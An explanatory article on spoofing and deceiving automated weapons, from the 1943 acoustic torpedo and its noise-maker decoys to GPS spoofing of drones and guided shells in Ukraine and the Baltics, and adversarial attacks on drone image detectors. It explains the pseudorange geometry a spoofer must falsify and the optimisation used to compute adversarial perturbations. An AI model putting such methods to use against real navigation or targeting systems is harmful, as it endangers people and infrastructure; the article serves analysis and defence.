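# Spoofing and adversarial exploitation of automated weapon and battle-management systems

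## How automated weapons can be deceived

An automated weapon does part of its work without a person at the controls, such as holding its course, steering itself onto a target or choosing when to explode. Larger systems of computers and radio links serve a whole ship, air-defence unit or army by gathering reports from many sensors and working out what to shoot at, and with which weapon. All of them act on physical signals such as sound, heat, radar echoes, radio transmissions and pictures, which an opponent can also produce. Spoofing means feeding a system false signals that it accepts as genuine. During the Second World War, for example, minesweepers towed loud noise-makers to set off sound-triggered mines from a safe distance.

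### What the machine does

Designers have automated four main jobs in individual weapons. The first is navigation, in which the weapon tracks its position and course using gyroscopes or radio signals from satellites (which a transmitter on the ground can imitate). Homing is steering toward the source of a signal, such as a hot engine or a noisy propeller. In target recognition, the weapon compares what its sensor measures with a stored pattern to distinguish tanks from lorries, or ships from waves. Fuzing determines when the warhead explodes. A naval weapons textbook hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes the fuze as essentially a device with two states, which must stay inert until a real target appears and then work within a fraction of a millisecond. A guidance system can recover from a brief fault, and a tracking radar can tolerate many false alarms, but a fuze that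 triggers on the wrong object uses up the warhead.

A battle-management system is the set of computers, links and displays that combines sensor reports, tracks and ranks targets, and assigns weapons to them. It starts with detection, which registers that something is there. Tracking joins successive detections into a path with a course and speed. Identification labels the track as friendly, hostile or neutral. Ranking orders the hostile tracks by the danger they pose, and weapon assignment matches each to a gun or missile. A false detection that passes the early steps is treated like any other target in the later ones. A decision-support system is less directly involved in firing; it analyses data and recommends targets or plans to a military staff.

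*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) classifies the human's role in this chain by whether the machine waits for approval. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, it keeps engaging unless a supervisor stops it. A machine-only decision is a decision to engage that no person approves or can stop in time. Supervised systems can end up making such decisions because, as Scharre points out, a supervisor needs time to notice a failure and work out a response, and a fast engagement may be over by then. Systems that require approval are vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

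One weapon can fall under two of these headings. A submarine captain approves the launch of a homing torpedo, but what the torpedo turns toward some minutes later is a machine-only decision.

### Jamming, spoofing and decoys

A sensor recognises a target by its signature, the target's pattern of sound, heat, radar echo, radio emission or appearance. A decoy is an object or emitter that imitates a real target's signature. Jamming is cruder than spoofing or decoys. It covers a signal with noise so that a receiver cannot use it. The operator of a jammed radar usually knows that something is wrong, whereas a spoofed radar seems to work normally while showing aircraft that do not exist.

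*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes stealth, which makes a system miss a real target, from deception by decoy, which makes it report false ones. False reports do harm even if a person checks every one, because checking takes staff time and the side under attack may eventually have to ignore the system altogether.

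An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model misread it. Data poisoning corrupts a model's training data so that the model later behaves wrongly. An input is out of distribution if it is unlike the training data, and test results are a poor guide to how the model will handle such an input.

### Why a measured error rate stops meaning much

Most of these machines, old and new, apply the same kind of rule. A sensor takes a measurement, a circuit or program turns it into a score *s*, and the system acts if *s* is greater than a threshold *t*. Setting *t* low lets harmless things trigger the system, while setting it high lets real targets through. Engineers pick a compromise by testing against recorded background and real targets, and they report the result as error rates.

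A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate on random clutter will raise about ten false alarms per thousand stray objects. If an opponent finds one object that scores above the detector's threshold, presenting it a thousand times will produce about a thousand false alarms. The 1% rate is still correct for random clutter, but it is an average weighted by how often each object occurs naturally, and it does not apply when an opponent chooses which objects the detector sees and how often.

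An object that triggers a false alarm can be quick to find. If each random try has a 1% chance of success, the first false alarm takes 100 tries on average, and the chance of at least one in 300 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A better detector, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, raises the average to 10,000 tries, which is impractical in combat but manageable with a captured detector in a laboratory. Few opponents search at random, however. They know what the detector is meant to find, so they start by copying that.

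The example is idealised. Distance, weather and viewing angle all disturb a measurement, so a good decoy might work nine times in ten, and a system that compares several kinds of sensors forces the opponent to imitate several signatures at once. But Zhang and colleagues did measure a gap between the two error rates. They trained a small image classifier that labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 8% when an attacker with full knowledge of the model chose the alterations, and to 18% when the attacker had to guess at both the model and its training data. These attacks changed the digital pictures directly. The researchers concluded that, for military systems in the field, hiding objects this way is considerably harder than the academic literature implies, and that cheaper methods often work better.

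Scharre calls the underlying weakness brittleness. An automated system does what its programmers specified, even when a person would see that the instruction made no sense. An opponent who can predict that behaviour can exploit it without breaking into any software, which Scharre calls "behavioral hacking". An input that works on one copy of a weapon will tend to work on all the others.

### How an opponent finds the input

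Captured equipment is the best source of information about a weapon, because it can be tested in private any number of times. Espionage, prisoners and broken codes can supply design details before a weapon appears, although some of those details will be wrong. Listening to emissions works against anything that transmits. U-boats carried receivers that warned them of Allied radar, until the Allies moved to a shorter wavelength that those receivers could not pick up. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of the Atlantic Volume 3 Technical Intelligence from Allied Communications Intelligence* covers this episode.

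An opponent can also provoke a reaction and watch it, for example by flying toward a defended coast to see which radars switch on and when. Otherwise, the opponent has to learn by trial and error in combat, which is slow and deadly. It also yields poor data, since there is often no evidence of why a weapon missed.

### The acoustic torpedo of 1943

In under two years, Germany introduced the T5 torpedo in secret, the Allies found a countermeasure, and Germany tried to fix the weapon. The Germans called it *Zaunkönig* (wren) and the British called it the Gnat. A U-boat fired it on a straight course to meet its target. Once it came close enough to a loud noise, it steered toward the source until it hit. According to the reference site NavWeaps, the designers tuned the torpedo to the noise of bubbles collapsing around the propellers of an escort ship moving at 10 to 18 knots.

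The German acoustic torpedo had two underwater microphones in its nose, pointing to either side of its heading. When the signal on one side exceeded the signal on the other by a set amount, the rudder turned the torpedo toward the louder side, whether or not a ship was there. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a chapter of the US Navy's wartime operations research, describes the compromise in choosing that amount. If it was too small, stray background noise would swing the rudder, but if it was too large, the torpedo had to come closer to a ship before it would respond.

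By early 1943 the Allies had intelligence that Germany was producing a torpedo that followed sound, and by May the British had estimates of its speed, turning circle and range. U-boat command withheld details from its crews and, well into 1944, from its Japanese allies. But the declassified codebreaking history *Armament (Torpedoes and Anti-aircraft Guns)* credits radio intelligence with revealing the nature of the torpedo before a U-boat first fired one in action. Prisoners provided more information, some of it false. They also said the main targets would be the escorts, which had not occurred to the Allies. Escorts had always been hard to hit because they were small, fast and quick to turn, but their speed also made them louder and so easier for the new torpedo to hit.

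The first attacks came on 20–22 September 1943, against two North Atlantic convoys. U-boats sank three escorts and six merchant ships, and acoustic torpedoes sank at least two of the escorts. Countermeasures followed quickly because most of the technology already existed. Minesweepers were towing pairs of parallel bars or pipes that clashed together in the flow of water, making far more noise than a ship. American factories had a version for use against torpedoes in production by July. *Canadian Innovations in Naval Acoustics from World War II to 1967* (Tollefsen, 2018) recounts that three men at the naval laboratory in Halifax, Canada, designed a decoy from steel rods and spare bolts on the evening they heard about the torpedo. Seventeen days later, crews were fitting it to ships. These devices were decoys rather than jammers because the torpedo was built to follow a ship's noise, and they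 gave it a louder source to follow.

It was hard to determine whether one noise-maker was enough. A torpedo chasing a noise-maker 200 yards behind a ship could run over it from the rear and end up pointing at the ship. If its microphones picked up sound from behind, it would turn back toward the noise-maker, but otherwise the ship would be the loudest thing it could detect. The British therefore towed two noise-makers side by side, in a bulky arrangement they named Foxer, while the Americans settled for one.

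In June 1944 the US Navy captured the submarine U-505 with two T5 acoustic torpedoes aboard. Measurements showed that the torpedo was much less sensitive to sound from behind than American calculations had assumed, so relying on a single noise-maker looked risky. But in about twenty runs of the captured torpedoes against American decoys that October, one noise-maker gave good protection, because the torpedo swung so widely that it never passed straight over the decoy. Engineers learned why it swung so widely only after the war. With ordinary ship noise, the rudder responded to a difference of 2 to 3 decibels between the two sides. The loud clatter of the noise-maker's pipes raised the required difference above 12 decibels, more than the microphones could deliver, so the rudder stayed hard over until the torpedo had turned well away.

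This protection had drawbacks for the ships. The towline restricted their movements, and the noise interfered with the sonar they needed to find submarines and gave U-boats early warning of their approach. A torpedo heading for the noise-maker could also hit a ship in its path, so captains had to avoid steering straight at a submarine, an awkward restriction for ships meant to attack submarines. Foxer was especially unpopular. Legion Magazine's *GNATs versus CATs* quotes a Canadian naval engineer who found it "complicated, cumbersome to stream or to pick up". A later Canadian model weighed 36 kilograms, and one man could deploy it.

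It is hard to say how much the decoys achieved. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* lists 51 probable T5 hits by the end of the war in Europe. Forty were on ships that probably had no countermeasure in use, four on ships moving slowly to stay quiet, and seven on ships towing noise-makers. This split looks favourable to the decoys but is inconclusive, because nobody on the Allied side could count the torpedoes that missed or knew how many had run at ships with decoys. NavWeaps puts the total number of T5s fired at 640, which would make the overall hit rate about 8%. Some of the failures were probably duds.

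The Germans thought they were doing much better. In January 1945 the Japanese naval attaché in Berlin reported a hit rate of 43%. Part of the reason may be that a captain who heard an explosion could easily have claimed a hit, although a T5 could also go off without hitting a ship. The British intelligence summary *German U-boat Torpedoes and Mines* lists several other causes, including the turbulence of a ship's wake and the torpedo's own unsteady sinking at the end of a run.

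This slowed adaptation. In *Current Order No. 65 of October 1944*, about a year after the first noise-makers went to sea, U-boat command still only suspected that they were in use. It advised captains to fire another type of torpedo where conditions suited, preferably one that ran a preset zigzag and did not home on sound. Otherwise they should fire the T5 anyway, and the order listed positions almost directly behind the target as still offering a good chance of a hit. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the electronic warfare of the same period that the advantage lay with the side that was quicker to notice that an opponent had defeated a device, withdraw it and issue a replacement. Germany developed a replacement, the T11, which was less susceptible to the towed noise-makers, but the war ended before any U-boat used it in combat.

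## False satellite signals against guided shells and drones

Unlike the acoustic torpedo, which turned toward the loudest noise, a satellite-guided shell has no sensor pointed at its target. The gun crew load the target's coordinates before firing, and the shell steers toward them by continually estimating its own position. An opponent can therefore send the shell to the wrong place by making that estimate wrong, without having to imitate the target.

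### How a receiver finds its position

The satellites of the American Global Positioning System (GPS) carry atomic clocks. Each one broadcasts a signal that contains the time of sending and the satellite's position. A receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is cheap and always slightly off, which makes every distance wrong by the same amount, so engineers call the result a pseudorange. For satellite number *i*, leaving out small corrections such as the delay in the atmosphere, the equation is:

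*ρᵢ* = √[(*x* − *xᵢ*)² + (*y* − *yᵢ*)² + (*z* − *zᵢ*)²] + *cb*

Here *ρᵢ* is the pseudorange, (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*, *zᵢ*) is the satellite's position, (*x*, *y*, *z*) is the receiver's position, *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the amount by which the receiver's clock is ahead. Each satellite provides one equation, so the receiver needs at least four satellites in view to solve for the four unknowns *x*, *y*, *z* and *b*.

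Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a false delay of one microsecond on one signal adds about 300 metres to its pseudorange. If every signal has the same delay, every pseudorange grows by about 300 metres. The receiver can then solve all the equations with the same *x*, *y* and *z* by increasing *b* by a microsecond, so its clock is wrong but its position is unchanged.

To shift the position a receiver calculates, the false delays must differ between satellites. With exactly four satellites, delaying a single signal produces a wrong position without any warning, because four equations in four unknowns normally have a solution. With five or more, the equations become inconsistent and the receiver can detect the error, so a convincing spoofer has to falsify all the signals consistently. For a receiver to place itself 300 metres too far east, a satellite low in the east must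 appear about 300 metres closer than it is and one low in the west about 300 metres farther away, while the apparent distance to one directly overhead hardly changes.

GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres up, and their signals are so faint at the ground that a much closer transmitter can easily overpower them. If the transmitter sends noise, the receiver loses its fix and the weapon can switch to other sensors. But the receiver can still calculate a position from a consistent set of false signals, so the weapon would keep navigating by satellite even though that position is wrong.

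### Iran's claim and the Texas test

In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170, a stealthy American surveillance drone, with little visible damage. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, an Iranian engineer speaking anonymously said that the Iranians had brought it down by spoofing. They had overpowered its GPS signals and made it land as though it had reached its home base in Afghanistan, he said. By his account, they had picked a landing place at the same altitude as the base and on the same latitude or longitude, so they had to falsify only one coordinate.

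American experts doubted nearly every step. Iran would have had to find a stealth aircraft, jam its encrypted military GPS signals for a long time at high altitude, and then substitute signals that the drone would accept. A senior US official called the claim "ludicrous" in Fox News' *Iran hijacked spy drone with GPS hack*, and others blamed a malfunction. The Iranians answered that a drone falling out of control would have suffered more damage. But they had covered the landing gear when they showed the aircraft, and several experts suspected that the cover hid that kind of damage.

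Defense One's *Iran claims it hijacked RQ-170 by GPS tampering* (2011) noted that Western military experts and published papers made it plausible that the RQ-170 was spoofed. One conjecture was that the drone switched to unencrypted civil signals when it lost the military ones. But the case is too poorly documented to count as an example of successful spoofing, because the evidence for spoofing is a claim by one unnamed engineer, and the denials come from officials who would have had good reason to hide such a weakness.

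The evidence from Texas is much better, though it covers less. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a test the team carried out on 19 June 2012 at the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was the university's own unmodified helicopter drone, about five feet long and similar to those that police forces used. It hovered about 60 feet above the desert while a transmitter on a hilltop 620 metres away sent false civil GPS signals. These indicated that the drone was climbing, so its autopilot flew it downward. A safety pilot stood by to take over.

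A second sensor protects only the quantities that it alone supplies. The drone took its vertical position from an altimeter and ignored the GPS height, but its software combined all the sensors into one estimate and used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height. False speed data was enough to force the drone down.

Shepard and colleagues also found it easy to make a drone crash but hard to steer it precisely. To steer it, the spoofer has to know the drone's real position to within metres, in real time, and predict how the autopilot will respond to the false positions.

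The test showed that spoofing could take over a civil drone. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) called it the first known unequivocal demonstration. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives that July, Humphreys compared civil GPS signals to Monopoly money, which has a detailed design but no protection against counterfeiting. The drone industry's association replied that the aircraft had been low and stationary, with minimal safeguards, and that the software had taken the team four years to write. These were fair points about the difficulty in 2012, but they are less reassuring about a state with an electronic warfare service and a decade to practise.

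### Guided shells and bombs in Ukraine

Excalibur is an American 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers by GPS and an inertial navigation system, which calculates the shell's position from a known starting point by measuring its accelerations and turns. Kyiv Post reports that it is accurate to about 4 metres at up to 50 kilometres. Ukrainian researchers collected data on nearly 3,000 of these shells, fired between December 2022 and August 2023 on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts. The share that hit their targets fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% by August.

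The study is confidential. The New York Times saw one Ukrainian report and heard a description of another. In May 2024, The Washington Post, which obtained internal Ukrainian assessments, reported a similar fall, from over 50% to under 10%, based on direct visual observation. The Ukrainian analysts blamed Russian jamming, but cautioned that crews had fired far fewer shells late in the period and that nobody had observed where many of them landed.

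This caveat makes the final figure uncertain, but it probably does not account for the fall. If observers saw only 50 shells land in August and three hit, the measured rate would be 6%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, still far below 55%. A bigger worry is that the observed shells may not have been typical, for instance if crews had saved them for distant or heavily defended targets.

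The evidence that Excalibur became less effective is stronger than the evidence that jamming was the cause. Kyiv Post pointed out that poor target coordinates, especially a wrong elevation, would also cause misses, and that crews who skipped some of the slow preparation would have hit less often. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, and Ukrainian officials could not say why. Some of those shells did not use GPS, so satellite jamming cannot explain their decline. Jamming is still the most likely main cause for Excalibur, because several other GPS-guided weapons became less effective as Russia moved more jammers to the front.

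The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, reached Ukraine in February 2023, and its hit rate dropped within weeks. Bombs missed by 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres, and the larger misses are hard to explain by jamming alone. According to the US Air Force, half of all JDAMs should land within 5 metres of the target with GPS and within 30 metres without it, as long as the aircraft supplies a good starting position and the bomb glides for no more than 100 seconds.

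The time limit exists because inertial errors grow quickly. A constant accelerometer error *a* produces a position error of roughly ½*at*² after *t* seconds. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, produces a miss of 50 metres after 100 seconds and about 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. A bomb that has good navigation data at release and then loses GPS should therefore land near its target. Either some of the JDAMs had poor data at release, or false GPS signals gave them wrong positions on the way down. Published accounts do not establish which happened, though the first is possible because it is unclear how much navigation data Ukraine's Soviet-designed jets could pass to the bombs.

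The manufacturer delivered an improved version of the bomb in May 2023. Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, but the rate was above 60% for much of the year, and Ukraine kept using the bombs. Excalibur did not recover in this period, and Ukrainian crews had largely abandoned it before the United States stopped deliveries in late 2023.

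Rockets from the HIMARS launcher destroyed ammunition depots and command posts in 2022. One senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that the rockets became "completely ineffective" in the second year of the war. Ukraine's official position was that they were still useful but could miss by 15 metres or more under jamming. A miss of that size matters much more against a pontoon bridge than against a large depot.

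Several responses helped. Ukrainian units attacked known jammers with drones before firing HIMARS rockets, which worked in some cases, and the Americans added equipment to the launchers to improve their positioning. Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile, was less affected because it has two means of navigation besides GPS. Ukraine's command also asked for old unguided rockets that scatter small bombs over a wide area, because jamming does not affect unguided weapons.

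The GBU-39 small-diameter bomb performed best, with nearly 90% of those dropped from aircraft hitting their targets. The Ukrainian documents credited its small size, which made it harder for Russian systems to detect and intercept, but it is unclear how small size would protect it from satellite jamming. A version adapted for launch from the ground failed. The Pentagon's head of acquisition said that one adapted weapon, which outside experts took to be this one, had failed for several reasons, including jamming.

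These accounts came partly from Ukrainian officials who wanted faster upgrades and so had reason to stress the failures. They also predicted that the weapons then working well would decline within a year. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, estimated that a new weapon stays at its peak for only about two weeks, about as long as the Canadians took to get their first noise-makers aboard ships in 1943.

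### Ukrainian drones in Baltic airspace

By 2026 the most visible effects of false satellite signals were in countries that were not fighting. Ukraine was sending long-range drones to attack Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland, on routes close to the NATO members Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Some of the drones went astray and crossed into NATO territory.

Darius Kuliešius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said in May 2026 that Russia had increased its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, its Baltic exclave between Lithuania and Poland, from three in early 2025 to 36. He put their reach at 450 kilometres but did not explain how this was measured, according to Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026). Interference rose sharply during Ukrainian drone attacks. At those times, online bus timetables in the Lithuanian port of Klaipėda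 stopped working because they use GPS to track the buses. Russia has denied interfering with navigation.

The 450-kilometre range is possible for a transmitter near sea level only if the receiver is about 12 kilometres up, where airliners fly, because GPS-frequency signals travel in nearly straight lines and the curve of the Earth limits their reach. A drone at 500 metres would be below the horizon beyond roughly 90 kilometres. Researchers in Poland and the United States have traced Baltic interference to two sites on the Kaliningrad coast, according to C4ISRNET's *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026). These sites could disturb air traffic over much of the region, but they are poorly placed to affect low-flying drones on their way to the Gulf of Finland.

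Drones came down in all three Baltic states in March 2026, and one hit the chimney of an Estonian power station. On 7 May a drone exploded at an oil storage site in Rēzekne, Latvia, 40 kilometres from the Russian border, damaging four empty tanks but hurting nobody. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, counted two drones that day, while Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* counted three, one of which flew out again. Latvia's defence minister resigned over the country's weak air defences, and the prime minister lost office soon afterwards. Rēzekne is some 500 kilometres from the two coastal sites in Kaliningrad, so if Russian signals diverted these drones, transmitters on the Russian mainland are the likelier source.

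On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down a drone over Estonia, the first time an allied jet had destroyed a drone believed to be Ukrainian. The next day a drone alert sent Lithuania's members of parliament into shelters. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counted nine incidents in the three countries in all of 2025 and at least 15 in 2026 by 21 May, although not all of the drones were Ukrainian.

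The problem persisted into November. Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reproduced a map for 3 November that showed satellite interference along almost the whole of NATO's eastern flank. Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026) reported that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night before 11 November, during Ukrainian strikes on Russia. NATO scrambled jets, and people in all three Baltic countries received brief warnings to take shelter.

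*GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes further interference that month, reaching as far as Stockholm. A Finnair flight had to break off its approach to Kuopio in Finland and land from another direction. A Danish naval officer mostly blamed Russia for the Stockholm interference, and an analyst traced it to a ship sailing with its tracker off. If the analyst is right, counting antennas in Kaliningrad leaves out part of the network.

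### Whether the diversions are deliberate

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said on 10 May that investigations had proved that Russia was deliberately diverting the drones. Höller called this the strongest public confirmation so far, but Ukraine had just damaged an ally's property and had an obvious interest in blaming Russia. More than two weeks later, a Ukrainian military source said that investigators were still trying to determine how Russia was making the drones veer off course, according to Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026). The report also quoted the foreign ministry's spokesman as saying that Ukraine had intelligence of Russian intent.

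Others think the drones stray because Russia is defending its ports. *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, calls claims of systematic redirection "likely exaggerated". It notes that only a few of the hundreds of drones Ukraine has launched toward north-western Russia have crossed into NATO countries. A Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine deliberately flew drones close to the border because Russia would not want to fire into NATO territory. Ukraine denied this. If the source is right, a modest navigation error would be enough to carry a drone across the border.

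Such errors can occur without false signals. A drone that has lost its satellite fix to jamming must rely on its inertial system, and a heading error of one degree takes it about 9 kilometres off course over 500 kilometres. The number of incidents is also weak evidence of intent, because a drone that veers east comes down in Russia and never appears in a Baltic count. The counts therefore cannot show whether drones veer toward NATO territory more often than toward Russia.

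Drift is a less satisfying explanation for Rēzekne, where the drone flew 40 kilometres into Latvia and exploded at an oil depot, the kind of target Ukraine was attacking in Russia. It is possible that somebody steered it there, but the Texas team had found precise control difficult even with a hovering drone in plain view, and guiding a fast one to a particular depot would be far harder. Just Security discusses another possibility, that jamming left the drone to rely on image-recognition software, which mistook the Latvian depot for a Russian one. This would explain the choice of target without a Russian operator, but it is conjecture, and there is no public evidence that this drone carried such software.

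The most likely explanation is that Russia transmits false and jamming signals to protect its ports, knowing and accepting that some drones will end up in neighbouring countries. Just Security argues that Russian operators must at least have been aware of the risk after the incidents in March, and that the diversions violated Baltic sovereignty whether or not Russia intended them. Russia could also have a deliberate policy of sending drones into NATO countries, but proving this would require something like the navigation records of a recovered drone, showing a series of false positions that led it west.

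Russia denies steering the drones and accuses the Baltic states of letting Ukraine attack through their airspace, a charge they deny. The accusation resurfaced after a reported drone attack on Kaliningrad on 21 November. *Russia tied its Kaliningrad drone scare to Lithuania* (Zoria, 2026) quotes Lithuania's crisis chief as saying there was no factual confirmation of any explosions there.

### What the countermeasures leave exposed

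Newer Ukrainian long-range drones carry antennas made up of several elements. The receiver can combine the elements' outputs in proportions that suppress signals from the direction of a strong transmitter. This works well against a single source on the ground, because most of the satellites are elsewhere in the sky and the receiver needs only four. *Jamming JDAM*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, explains that transmitters in several directions force the receiver to block out more of the sky, until too few satellites are left.

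Encryption prevents an opponent without the key from forging military satellite signals, because the receiver can reject any signal that lacks the right code. But strong enough noise will still drown out the real signal. An electronic warfare specialist told RUSI that an opponent might also pick up the encrypted signal and rebroadcast it more strongly with subtle changes. In principle, delay alone can mislead the receiver, since it works out its position from arrival times and a late copy still carries the right code. Encryption also doesn't protect a weapon that falls back on civil signals when it loses the military ones, as the RQ-170 was conjectured to have done.

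An inertial system uses no outside signal that could be jammed or spoofed, but its position estimate drifts over time. A glide bomb that loses GPS for a minute or two can still land close to its target, but a drone that flies for hours needs regular corrections, and if these come from satellites, false signals can corrupt them. Designers can have the drone reject any satellite position that differs too much from the inertial estimate, though they then face the same compromise as the designers of the acoustic torpedo. A tight limit rejects good corrections whenever the inertial system has drifted, and loosening it means accepting positions with moderate errors.

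Another approach is to destroy the transmitter. A powerful jammer is easy to locate because of its strong signal, and RUSI suggests that this may explain some of Russia's losses of such equipment. The jammer can also disrupt its own side's radios and navigation. But only a country at war has the option of attacking it. The Baltic states can locate and count the antennas in Kaliningrad but can do little else about them. Ukraine also flies drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and need no radio link, but the cable's cost and length rule them out for targets hundreds of kilometres away.

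Terrain matching lets a weapon navigate without satellites. Storm Shadow compares the ground along its route with a stored map, and the newer Ukrainian drones have cameras as well as inertial backups. One of these, the Sichen, appeared in April 2026. Drones were still straying in November, but nobody has said whether they carried the new equipment, so this doesn't show that it failed.

A distant radio transmitter cannot feed false scenery to a camera, but camera navigation works only over terrain the computer can recognise. Fog, darkness and fresh snow make this harder, and open water offers almost nothing to match, which is a drawback on a route to ports on the Gulf of Finland. The stored pictures also go out of date as fields change colour and shelling flattens buildings. The computer usually searches only the part of the map near its current estimate, so a drone that has already drifted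 far may find no match or, worse, a false one. Camera navigation also does not protect a missile from air defences, and Russia has shot down some Storm Shadows that were navigating correctly.

Cameras also let a drone continue its mission after it loses contact with its operator, which is one reason jamming pushes armies toward more autonomous weapons. Some drones now also use the camera to pick out the target, so an opponent can deceive them with paint and plywood decoys.

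## Painted trucks and dummy soldiers against image-recognition drones

In late May 2026, photographs appeared on social media of Russian army trucks covered in bold white stripes. Ukraine was attacking supply routes far behind the front, partly with the Hornet, an American-made attack drone whose software can pick out targets. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks: roughly straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls. Both extended over the wheels and tyres. Pro-Russian bloggers said the paint was meant to confuse drones that use AI to find vehicles.

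The patterns resemble the "dazzle" paint that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917. Dazzle made it hard for a U-boat captain at a periscope to judge a ship's course and speed. The stripes on the trucks would instead have to stop software from recognising a truck at all.

How much that would help depends on what the Hornet does on its own. Its operators confirm or adjust targets that the onboard software may have picked out, and one operator can supervise several drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026). Some experts have suggested the Hornet can find and strike targets by itself, but a spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's government-backed defence innovation platform, said a human always authorises the strike.

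A person watching the video would easily spot a zebra-striped truck, which is far more conspicuous than a plain green one. But someone supervising several drones may look closely only at what the software marks. Requiring human approval can prevent an attack on an object the software has marked wrongly, but it doesn't help the supervisor find a truck the software failed to mark.

### How a detector labels a truck

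A colour picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue. An image detector is usually a neural network, a program that multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results and repeats the process through many layers. The early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to combinations such as a wheel or a windscreen. For each of many candidate rectangles in the picture, the last layer outputs a score for every type of object. In a common design, the detector converts the scores into confidences that add up to one:

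*pₖ* = exp(*zₖ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

Here *zₖ* is the score for object type *k* and *pₖ* is the confidence that the rectangle contains an object of that type. The detector draws a labelled box wherever the confidence exceeds a threshold and discards duplicate boxes.

Suppose a green truck scores 4 as a truck, 2 as a car and 1 as empty background. The confidence for "truck" is then 84%. If stripes lower the truck score to 2 and leave the other scores unchanged, the confidence drops to 42%, and a detector with a threshold of 60% reports nothing.

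During training, developers run labelled pictures through the network and adjust its weights to reduce errors. The network can come to rely on anything that regularly appears with trucks in those pictures, including standard army paint. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy pointed out that Russian vehicles often share camouflage schemes and markings, which become part of the learned pattern. Todd Humphreys, whose Texas team had spoofed the helicopter drone in 2012, said that dazzle paint pushes the trucks out of distribution, making them unlike the training pictures, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026).

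An unfamiliar truck will not necessarily get a low score, however. If the network relies mostly on outline and wheels, stripes may barely change the result. The painters were probably guessing, since they would need the Hornet's software to know what the stripes do.

Russia had tried something similar in 2023, when it covered parked bombers with old tyres. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models had difficulty identifying an aircraft with tyres on its wings. She offered it as a classic example and gave no figures.

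The accounts published in June and July 2026 give no figures for the stripes either. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quoted Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, as saying that the paint would do nothing to prevent strikes, though he had an obvious reason to say so. A Russian blogger also thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms. His view is slightly stronger evidence because it went against his own side's interest, but he added that only combat would settle the question.

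Ukraine could get a rough idea of whether the paint works in an afternoon by running its detectors on the photographs, though it would have no reason to publish the result. Russia would find it harder to tell, because a drone that flies past a striped truck leaves no evidence of whether the paint was the reason. Russia would learn little from counting surviving trucks unless similar unpainted trucks were using the same roads.

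### The Marines and the cardboard box

The best-known story about defeating a detector with something absent from its training data involves US Marines. Scharre tells it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), citing Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent several days training a detection system on Marines walking about, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of them.

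This is one official's recollection of an informal trial, with no published data behind it. The detector had been trained on a few days of people walking, so it was unusually easy to fool. Years of combat footage would include soldiers crawling, crouching and hiding under things. The story is good evidence that a narrow training set leaves gaps that people can find without any technical knowledge, but we can infer little from it about how large those gaps are in a fielded drone.

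### Patterns computed against a detector

Stripes and cardboard boxes are guesses. Someone who has a copy of the detector, or can build something like it, can calculate a change that causes an error. The general problem is to choose the change *δ* that solves:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

In this formula, *x* is the original picture, *y* is its correct label and *f* is the model. *L* is the loss, a measure of error that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The limit *ε* keeps the change small enough that a person would notice little or nothing, often by capping how much any single pixel's value can change.

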